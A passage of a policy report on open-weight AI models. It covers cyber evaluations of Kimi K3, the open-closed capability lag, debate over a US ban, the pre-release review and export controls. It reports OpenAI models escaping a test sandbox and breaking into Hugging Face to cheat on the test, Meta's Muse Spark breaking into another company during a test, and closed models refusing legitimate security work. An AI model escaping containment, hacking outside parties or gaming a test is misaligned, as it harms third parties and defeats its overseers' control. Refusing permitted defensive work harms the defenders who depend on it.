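| Flaws exploited as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | Not stated | 6 and 7 for the two best |

K3 was therefore well behind the closed models but ahead of anything people could already download. Its results on the network attack varied widely around the average. One of the ten attempts reached the end, so the other nine must have stopped at around step 15 on average. The one success matters more than the average to an attacker who can try many targets.

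K3's safeguards were its weakest part and did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the network. The evaluators had to switch off the protections around the American models, but not K3's, to measure what the models could do. An ordinary customer of a closed service would therefore get less help than the table suggests. CAISI had found earlier in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards also allowed exploit development. Moonshot can't blame K3's weak safeguards on open release, because at the time of the test it still controlled every copy and could have trained the model to refuse more.

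Nobody was defending the simulated network, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through it for an attacker. The institutes concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems when directed to and given initial access. Moonshot's hosting of the model also limited them to a few tests, and they based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They report no attempt to fine-tune K3 for hacking, so their test was much milder than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

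The results also went out of date quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, was far better at hacking than K3.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Around the time of the joint July evaluation of K3, Britain's AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. AISI gave both kinds of model the same tasks, matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results, and counted the months between their release dates.

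AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest suited an expert with more than ten years of it. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

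The lag of four to seven months applies to the best open-weight model, and others can be further behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but more than seven months behind in the simulated network, because it did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

AISI trusts the network results less because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or couldn't follow a long plan. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

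It isn't clear that the gap is still narrowing. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI, bases its estimate on a different set of tests comparing GLM-5.3 with closed models. Fasano and colleagues found GLM-5.3 building complete exploits about five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. These estimates use different methods, so they don't establish a trend.

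#### What defenders can do with the time

Because open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, defenders have a chance to use the closed models before attackers have something similar without safeguards. Anthropic planned for this in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August.

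Finding a software flaw protects users only once the software's maker fixes it and they install the fix. A browser that updates itself may be safe within days, but a factory or hospital running old equipment may still be unsafe after a year, so a five-month lead does little for it. Defenders also lose the benefit of the lead if the closed models refuse to help them.

Some attackers may not care about having the latest model, because older capabilities are much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone attacking thousands of poorly defended targets might well choose DeepSeek.

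### The industry letter

On July 24 Microsoft published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 3. The letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot, as *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) points out, but it was plainly a response to the talk of a ban.

Three of their arguments are economic:

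- **Access.** Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices for every task.
- **Competition.** Open weights create rivalry among model developers and also among companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications, which lowers costs.
- **Control.** A customer can keep its data to itself, adapt the model, and avoid dependence on one supplier.

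The other arguments concern security. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", such as the developer's loss of control. But they argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate the attacks. They add that closed models can suffer break-ins, misuse and failures that outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, much as volunteers have made open-source software more secure.

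The comparison with software works better for finding problems than for fixing them, because people who run a web server want the repaired version, but an attacker will keep using whichever model is more helpful to them.

The letter asks the government to expand start-ups' access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions. It also asks policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft, and to deal with unlawful copying through narrower legal and commercial measures. This defence of distillation was the only part of the letter that surprised Willison.

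The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is compatible with a strict rule on misuse if a test before release counts as demonstrating harm. But if the harm must already have happened, the protection would come after people had downloaded the weights.

### The weights and Amodei's reply

Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that they took up 1.56 terabytes and that seven companies were already offering the model through the AI marketplace OpenRouter.

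Late that night Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic had not signed the letter, published a reply. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepted most of the letter's economic arguments.

Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes its models, and the worst model might be one it trained in secret. He proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stopping industrial-scale distillation.

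Amodei's second concern was misuse. He thought open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones because developers can't easily monitor or withdraw them. He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological risks and the model's own misbehaviour. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The results would show whether a particular open model was more dangerous, and whether its developer could reduce the danger.

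He also doubted that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while protecting a population takes years even in the best case. The few months by which open models trail closed ones in hacking would give defenders time to update some software, but the same lag in biology would be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. AISI measured only hacking, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

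Amodei wanted testing to settle such questions, but it can answer only part of them. Evaluators can measure how much a model helps an attacker. Whether defenders gain more from it depends on how quickly companies install updates and factories make vaccines, among other things that evaluators can't learn by testing the model.

Testing is also hard to impose on foreign developers, because the United States cannot compel a company in Beijing to submit a model before posting it online. In July 2026, nobody outside China had the power to delay K3, whatever the evaluators found. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government taking part. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to fear them.

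### Who stood to gain

Nearly everyone in the dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it gains when more companies run models themselves. Replit, which signed the letter, builds its products on other companies' models and wants them cheap. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggested that OpenAI may have feared a precedent for letting the government decide which models companies can offer.

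OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from closed models, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. A ban on Chinese rivals would have helped them. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed-model laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. The New York Times reported that both companies had pushed for restrictions on Chinese competitors, citing national security. That report doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei's denial, because limits on chips and distillation would hurt Chinese companies without banning their models.

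Companies did not always take the side that favored their own sales. Google and OpenAI signed the letter although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Amodei opposed a ban that would have protected Anthropic's sales, which makes that part of his position more credible. His testing proposal is more open to suspicion, since a rich laboratory can afford tests more easily than a small one. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), thought a capability threshold with exemptions for smaller developers was the right answer to this suspicion, but added that AI laboratories should not set the threshold alone.

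These interests are a good reason to check the companies' claims against events. An attack that same month provided one opportunity.

### What the Hugging Face break-in showed

In July, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of its models, which it had made less likely to refuse requests for the test. The models escaped the isolated test environment by exploiting a flaw in the software that supplied it with code packages. They then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to cheat on the test. According to Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack before anyone knew whose models were responsible.

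The incident supports the letter's claim that closed models are not inherently safe. Keeping the weights private did not prevent it, since the models could attack another company without leaving OpenAI's servers. But it is weak evidence about misuse, because nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face and the attack was an accident caused by the models' own behaviour.

It offers better support for the claim that defenders need models they control. Hugging Face's investigators turned to an open-weight model after closed ones refused to analyse the attack. Mishcon de Reya describes the same difficulty in security testing, where commercial models often refuse legitimate work even when the tester has written permission.

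Open weights are one solution. Another is for closed developers to verify defenders in advance and give them fewer restrictions. Mishcon de Reya favours this kind of tiered access, combined with accountability. It would avoid giving attackers the same access, but a victim without approval would have to apply in the middle of an emergency. Investigators may also be unwilling to send sensitive records to an outside company. Until closed developers solve these problems, taking open models away from defenders would leave them worse off.

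The open model helped with the investigation of the break-in after Hugging Face had already contained the attack. The attackers weren't using open weights, so the incident can't be used to measure how much criminals gain from them. It is therefore not evidence that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

#### The attacks on Korean banks

A series of break-ins at South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026 is more informative about criminals. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, writes that the attacks affected at least seven institutions and 68,000 people, whose personal data was reportedly exposed.

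The security company CrowdStrike attributed the attacks to someone who was probably a Chinese speaker and wanted money. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker used ARTEX, an automated tool for testing network security made by Chinese developers, with the models DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Days earlier, Nathan Lambert had pointed out that nobody had publicly linked GLM-5.3 to a serious attack.

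The attacks show that criminals use capable open-weight models, but they don't show how much difference those models made. Grok 4.6 is American, and the attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. With so many tools, the attacker might have succeeded even if one had been unavailable.

### Why a ban on domestic use would miss criminals

American companies would mostly obey a ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, DoorDash has sent some internal tasks to Kimi, and the maker of the programming tool Cursor built one of its models on a version of Kimi. Companies like these have lawyers and would put their businesses at risk by breaking the law.

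The person who attacked the Korean banks was already breaking more serious laws, so American rules on business software would have been irrelevant. Amodei likewise said in his reply that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The ban would therefore restrict the users who pose the least danger.

A ban would also be hard to enforce beyond large, visible companies. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in a CNBC interview, quoted on Slashdot, that the government could restrict its own agencies and contractors, but he called a ban on the open models themselves "ultimately impossible". Part of the difficulty, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, is that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without revealing where it came from.

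One version of the ban, which would have forbidden American cloud companies to host K3, might have hindered some criminals. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips, which few criminals own, so most would have to use a hosting company. But they could still use a host abroad, or Moonshot itself, where American authorities would be less likely to see the traffic.

The hardware barrier didn't last either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 appeared the next month with 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as K3, under a licence with few restrictions. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

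Requiring American hosts to look for abuse and cut off offenders would be more useful than forbidding them to offer the model. It would not disrupt Airbnb's customer service, and it would still make misuse harder for criminals who rent access. Moonshot could also require monitoring through its agreements with hosts. K3's licence already requires any hosting business with more than $20 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially, though Moonshot wrote this condition to make money. A developer that publishes its weights can therefore still influence large, law-abiding hosts, but not a criminal with a private copy.

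A restriction makes more sense for the House committees' other concerns, which are that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models and that the models may behave in ways ordinary tests don't detect. The committees compare this to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which spread because it was cheap and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. These risks fall on the organisation running the model, so it can protect itself by following a rule. That could justify keeping some models out of government agencies or power grids, regardless of one's view on misuse.

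After the industry's protests, the administration set aside the idea of a ban and concentrated on making American models more competitive. Officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese models in August, separately from the federal review of new models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By mid-November they had taken no action against the Chinese developers, but were considering whether to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Disclosure would show officials where the models are in use and might embarrass some companies into switching, but criminals would not disclose their use.

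## The US pre-release review that left out open-weight models

While the Trump administration debated what to do about Kimi K3, it was also finishing a scheme to test powerful American models before release. The scheme covered only closed models, even though developers can still fix or withdraw those after release if the test misses something.

### What the June order set up

The review grew out of fears about hacking, after Anthropic announced in April 2026 how well its Mythos model could hack. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the review. The agencies had to consult the Commerce Department and several White House offices.

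The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the NSA director would use to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for the developers of such models. Under it, a developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer would help the government choose. Those partners would use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure before its public release, so the total wait could exceed 30 days.

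Trump had declined to sign a nearly identical order less than two weeks earlier because he worried about stifling innovation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. That draft gave the government 90 days for pre-release review. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The signed order says nothing in its section on new models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Critics doubt that the review is voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it widely only after the administration agreed in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump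 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without any law behind it. The think tank often opposes Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

The order itself doesn't distinguish open models from closed ones. It selects models for review by their hacking ability. This test suits open-weight models well, because a benchmark of a model's abilities is still informative after someone removes its refusals. The order's main gap is biology, since a model that could help make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify for the review.

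### What officials told companies in August

The framework that officials presented to selected companies at the White House on August 4 excluded open-weight models. Axios' *Scoop* reported that it covered only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once developers had released them. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) added that the framework applied only to American models and was most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

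Officials did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". They asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. During the review, a model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and even the company's employees would have limited access. Officials from different parts of the administration would carry out the review together.

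All this comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them, because the White House did not publish the framework. Its defenders cited national security and said the document was still changing, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, replied that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. That distinction is sensible, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them, while knowing who reviews the model or how to appeal would not help it do so.

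In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

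### Why officials exempted open models, and what has changed since

MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against proposals to restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy thinks they "overshot" by also winning an exemption from safety reviews. Nvidia develops open-weight models as well as selling chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the briefing, Mitchell reports, though the timing alone doesn't show that Huang changed anyone's mind. None of the reported reasons for the exemption is that open-weight models are impossible to test.

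Some officials also worried that a test lasting up to 30 days could slow American developers of open models, WIRED reported in August, according to a summary on the Chinese news site Ifeng. But they thought exempting open models carried a risk too, because if only closed models could get the government's approval, businesses might avoid open ones even when they were cheaper.

The exemption was provisional from the start. At the August 4 meeting, officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models to the review. A White House official then told WIRED that this would probably happen in the coming months, once open models matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A fixed level like this is a better threshold than "state-of-the-art", which, like the EU's standard, would rise as the best closed models improved.

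Within weeks, the open model GLM-5.3 reached that level by one measure, nearly matching Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. But GLM-5.3 is Chinese, so a framework for American companies would not have covered it even if it had included open-weight models.

The administration does not appear to have added open models to the review by early December 2026. It has instead made more voluntary agreements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Nvidia and Meta, which both publish model weights, attended the White House meeting, and that officials were considering giving the accord legal force.

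On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations wants the task force to also address the security of open-weight models (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

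### Does the exemption follow from the objection?

The unworkability objection could justify the exemption, though officials reportedly had other reasons for it. The framework relies on the developer's control of the model. Secure storage, access logs and a gradual release to trusted partners serve no purpose once anyone can download the weights. A fix after release would not reach existing copies, and anyone could remove the safeguards that reviewers had approved.

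But the review takes place before release, when an open-weight developer still controls every copy. The developer could store the weights securely, log who uses them and let trusted partners try the model first, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. The framework already had a separate clause to protect open models after release, so officials could have included these models in the review without asking any developer for something it couldn't do.

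The case against the exemption is that a mistake with open weights is permanent. MacCarthy illustrates this with Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, broke into another company's systems during a test after a testing contractor accidentally left it connected to the internet. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to excuse that version from testing because of this plan. If Meta discovers a problem in version 1.1, it can change the model or shut it down, but it can't do that with copies of version 1.2 that others have downloaded. The break-in was the model's own misbehaviour rather than misuse, but the same reasoning applies to both.

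Early access is also more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The June order created a clearinghouse where companies and the government can find software flaws and coordinate fixes. Thirty days with a new model would let them fix some of those flaws before attackers got a copy that no one could monitor.

Defenders of the exemption could reply that open models lag behind closed ones, so officials already know roughly what the next one will be able to do. That is often true, but it supports a threshold based on capability. Including open models in the rules would burden their developers very little if no American open model is good enough at hacking to reach the threshold, and if one does reach it, the government should want to see it before anyone can download it. The main drawback would be uncertainty, since a start-up might struggle to raise money if investors couldn't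 tell whether its model would need a review. Publishing a clear threshold would mostly solve that.

### Who bears the delay

Closed developers can fairly complain that they alone have to wait. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by about four to seven months in hacking. If the lag is similar in other fields, a 30-day review uses up between a seventh and a quarter of a closed developer's lead. The developer's staff may also have to stop using their best model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders by leaving them with fewer regulatory obstacles.

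Some open-weight developers are unhappy too, because they fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. They told Nolan that they didn't know whether they could submit their own models for review. The government could address this by letting any developer volunteer, which would fit a voluntary framework. But that would not help with the riskiest releases, since a developer that expected a bad result could choose not to volunteer.

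Testing open and closed models of equal capability under the same rules would deal with both complaints among American companies. Chinese developers would still face no delay, which would put American developers of open models at a real disadvantage. But OpenAI and Anthropic already face that disadvantage, and the administration evidently considered it acceptable for their models.

### Enforcing tests through hosts and cloud companies

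MacCarthy wants Congress to replace the voluntary review with a mandatory one. Every highly capable model, open or closed, American or foreign, would need to pass a safety assessment to enter the US market. The government would ban models that failed, and would enforce the ban through sites where people download weights, such as Hugging Face, and cloud companies whose servers people use to run models, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

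The government already has some power to restrict foreign models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points to a Commerce Department programme for foreign information technology, which could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs. In 2024 the department used the programme to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the company to cooperate with the intelligence services. In January 2025 it used the programme against a whole category of products, connected-vehicle technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Both cases concerned foreign suppliers, so banning an American model that failed a test would probably require a new law.

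Someone other than the hosts would have to do the testing. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". But government evaluators can work quickly. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, though the Commerce Department then withheld the results for months. Just Security's article estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.

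The ban would work best on a model that an American company had not yet released. If the model failed the test, the company would keep the weights, and outsiders could get a copy only through theft or a leak. A foreign laboratory that ignored the test would be much harder to stop, because people could download its model before the ban took effect.

Ordering a host to take down a model's weights doesn't delete the copies people have saved on their own drives. If Z.AI stored GLM-5.3's weights as compactly as Moonshot stored Kimi K3's, they take up roughly 180 gigabytes and fit on a cheap portable drive. Running a large model is harder than storing it, so most people would have to rent the chips they need.

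A cloud company can easily remove a banned model from its catalogue, but stopping a customer from renting an empty server and uploading the weights is much harder. The company could compare uploaded files with the digital fingerprints of banned models, but it would have to inspect its customers' data, and even slight fine-tuning changes the fingerprint. Checking the identity of anyone who rents dozens of advanced chips would be less intrusive, but it would do little about smaller models that run on a few chips.

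People can also share weights directly, without a central site that the government could order to remove them. A 180-gigabyte file transfers in about four hours at 100 megabits per second. MacCarthy expects a ban to drive such models underground and make them as unattractive to ordinary users as other goods on the dark web. That would probably deter businesses and many casual misusers, who would have to search for a copy and trust that nobody had tampered with it. It would be little inconvenience to criminals who already buy stolen credit cards there.

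MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach foreign hosts, and proposes cooperation with China. The two countries already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres, and Washington could gain leverage by making access to the American market conditional on testing. The prospects for cooperation are uncertain. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October that Trump had rejected calls for closer cooperation.

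The attacks on South Korean banks show how much a ban on American hosting would depend on foreign hosts. Such a ban might not have affected the attacker's use of the two Chinese open-weight models. American companies could have, without a new law, cut off access to the closed tools the attacker also used.

MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people break those laws. The images are the better comparison because, like model weights, they are files that anyone can copy. Removing them from websites and prosecuting people who share them reduces their circulation but doesn't end it.

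A similar reduction would be worthwhile for fraud or routine hacking, but much less reassuring for biological weapons. Against biological weapons, nearly all the benefit of MacCarthy's proposal would come from testing models before publication, with the ban on hosting as a backup.

The assessment would also have to include a worst-case test. If reviewers tested only the version that refuses harmful requests, a dangerous model could pass, and hosts would then be free to distribute it.

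### What mandatory schemes would ask of an open-weight developer

Several other proposals would make testing compulsory. In June 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that the government should require rigorous tests of frontier models, and that releases should be "blocked or reversed" if a model did not meet high safety standards (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). An open-weight developer can comply with an order to block a release, but it can't reverse a release once others have downloaded the weights.

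The rest of Anthropic's proposal from that month is easier to meet, and an open-weight developer could do all of it. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have frontier developers test their models, publish the results and hire an independent evaluator. According to The Decoder, developers would also issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

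In his reply to the July letter on open weights, published by Anthropic, Amodei explicitly applied mandatory testing to both open and closed models. The most recent plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the company, speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and control over the general pace of frontier development.

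The first three could all apply before publication. Embedded evaluators, with access like an employee's, could be particularly useful at an open-weight company because they could see test results before it decided to publish. The speed limits are more complicated because a developer can limit how it uses its own model to build the next one, but once the weights are public, other laboratories can use them for the same purpose. A law would therefore have to limit whoever trains the new model, not only the developer of the old one.

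The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It would apply the same protections to restrictions on open-weight models. A temporary restriction on an open-weight model is useful mainly before the weights are published.

| Proposal | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public |
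|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy | Pass a safety assessment | Hosts and cloud companies must refuse a model that failed |
| Anthropic and Amodei, June | Test the model, publish results and hire an independent evaluator; do not release a model that fails | Report risks and incidents; "reverse" an unsafe release, which is impossible for existing copies |
| Amodei, July | Pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks | No added duty |
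| Amodei, November | Assess risks, accept tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators | Speed limits would have to cover others who use the weights to build new models |
| Center for American Progress | Obey a temporary restriction, subject to review by the courts | The restriction can stop new downloads from official sources but not existing copies |

Congress is also considering the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, co-sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, which would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Trahan argues that a civilian agency can be "seen and questioned", unlike the national security officials who run the current review. That would make it easier for a small open-weight developer to find out what the rules are. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, raises the same question as California's SB 1047 about whether a duty to shut down a model covers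 only the copies its developer controls.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on December 1 that Amodei's ideas had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Their leaders have joined calls for a bill, but Trump could veto it.

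## Export controls on model weights in the United States and China

While Congress debates new AI laws, the US government can already block technology exports. In June 2026 it used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's closed models. Four months later, China proposed controls that would require developers to notify the government before publishing a model's weights.

### How an export control works

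Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Usually BIS puts an item on a list, and a company that wants to send it abroad checks whether the destination, the recipient or the intended use requires a licence. If so, the company applies for one, and Commerce reviews the application with the State, Defense and Energy departments.

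The controls cover technical information as well as objects, so emailing a controlled design to a foreign factory is an export. Sharing the design with a foreign national inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. BIS can also act without listing an item, by privately notifying a company in an "is informed" letter that it needs a licence from then on.

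These rules generally exclude software and technology that anyone can already get, for example from a public website. One reason is that a licence can't keep a foreign army from using something it can download. Another is constitutional. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects the exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information, and notes that US sanctions law has a similar exception for "informational materials".

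The exclusion is unusually generous to open-weight developers, because publishing the weights exempts them from export controls. But it has exceptions. The regulations still cover files that a 3D printer can turn directly into the main part of a gun, even after someone has posted them online. People who publish source code for non-standard encryption must also notify the government. The government has therefore been willing to control a published file when it thought the file dangerous enough.

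### Bernstein, Junger and the argument from free speech

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code along with a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued.

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, so the licence was a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. The majority objected especially to the licensing process because officials could refuse on vague grounds and faced no firm deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

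Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him he would need a licence to export a textbook chapter containing such code electronically, but not on paper. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people can't.

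*Bernstein* and *Junger* are weaker precedents than they may seem, because neither case ended with a final judgment that the export controls were unconstitutional. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. The Sixth Circuit sent *Junger* back to a lower court to consider the new rules.

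Advocates of open release can still make a serious argument that requiring a licence to publish weights would be a prior restraint, just as it was for the encryption program Snuffle, because researchers publish weights to share their results and let others check them. The comparison is disputed on three main points.

One question is whether people can read weights. Programmers write source code for other programmers as well as for computers, but weights come from an automated process, and nobody can understand a model by reading billions of numbers. Weights are more like object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and the *Bernstein* majority expressly declined to decide whether object code was protected. But some researchers study weights directly to learn how models work, so weights have some use as a way of communicating.

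The Sixth Circuit said that the government has more freedom to regulate code than ordinary speech, because code also performs a function. A restriction can be lawful if it serves an important interest, such as national security, and limits speech no more than necessary. In 2001 another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it. A court could therefore accept that model weights are speech and still uphold restrictions on releasing them.

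The last dispute is about whether controls would achieve anything. The encryption controls failed largely because the mathematics was public and programmers in other countries could write equally strong software. Meta and the Center for Data Innovation cited this history in 2024 to argue against restricting open models. Reproducing a leading AI model is much harder because it takes enormous computing power, so controlling its weights could once have kept the technology scarce for longer. Such controls become less effective whenever a foreign laboratory publishes a comparable model, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

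No American court has decided whether the government may require a licence to publish weights. A court would probably strike down a vague and open-ended requirement. A requirement would be much more likely to survive if it covered only models with a demonstrated dangerous capability and included published criteria, a short deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, because it would avoid most of what the judges disliked in *Bernstein*.

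### The 2025 rule that covered only closed weights

The Biden administration put model weights on the control list in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips. The rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that it left out models whose weights were freely available to the public.

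AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), which reproduces the text, sets out controls on closed model weights that extended beyond direct exports from the United States. Companies based in certain allied countries could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them in a secure facility outside China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company produced abroad in a data centre that used controlled American chips. The controls still applied if the weights were fine-tuned or compressed. Cloud companies that trained such a model for a customer from outside the allied group were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it.

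Whether the rule applied to a closed model also depended on what rivals could already download. According to the National Law Review, a company might have to compare its model with a published open-weight one to find out whether it was controlled. The EU's code of practice similarly exempts companies from guarding a model that is inferior to a free one.

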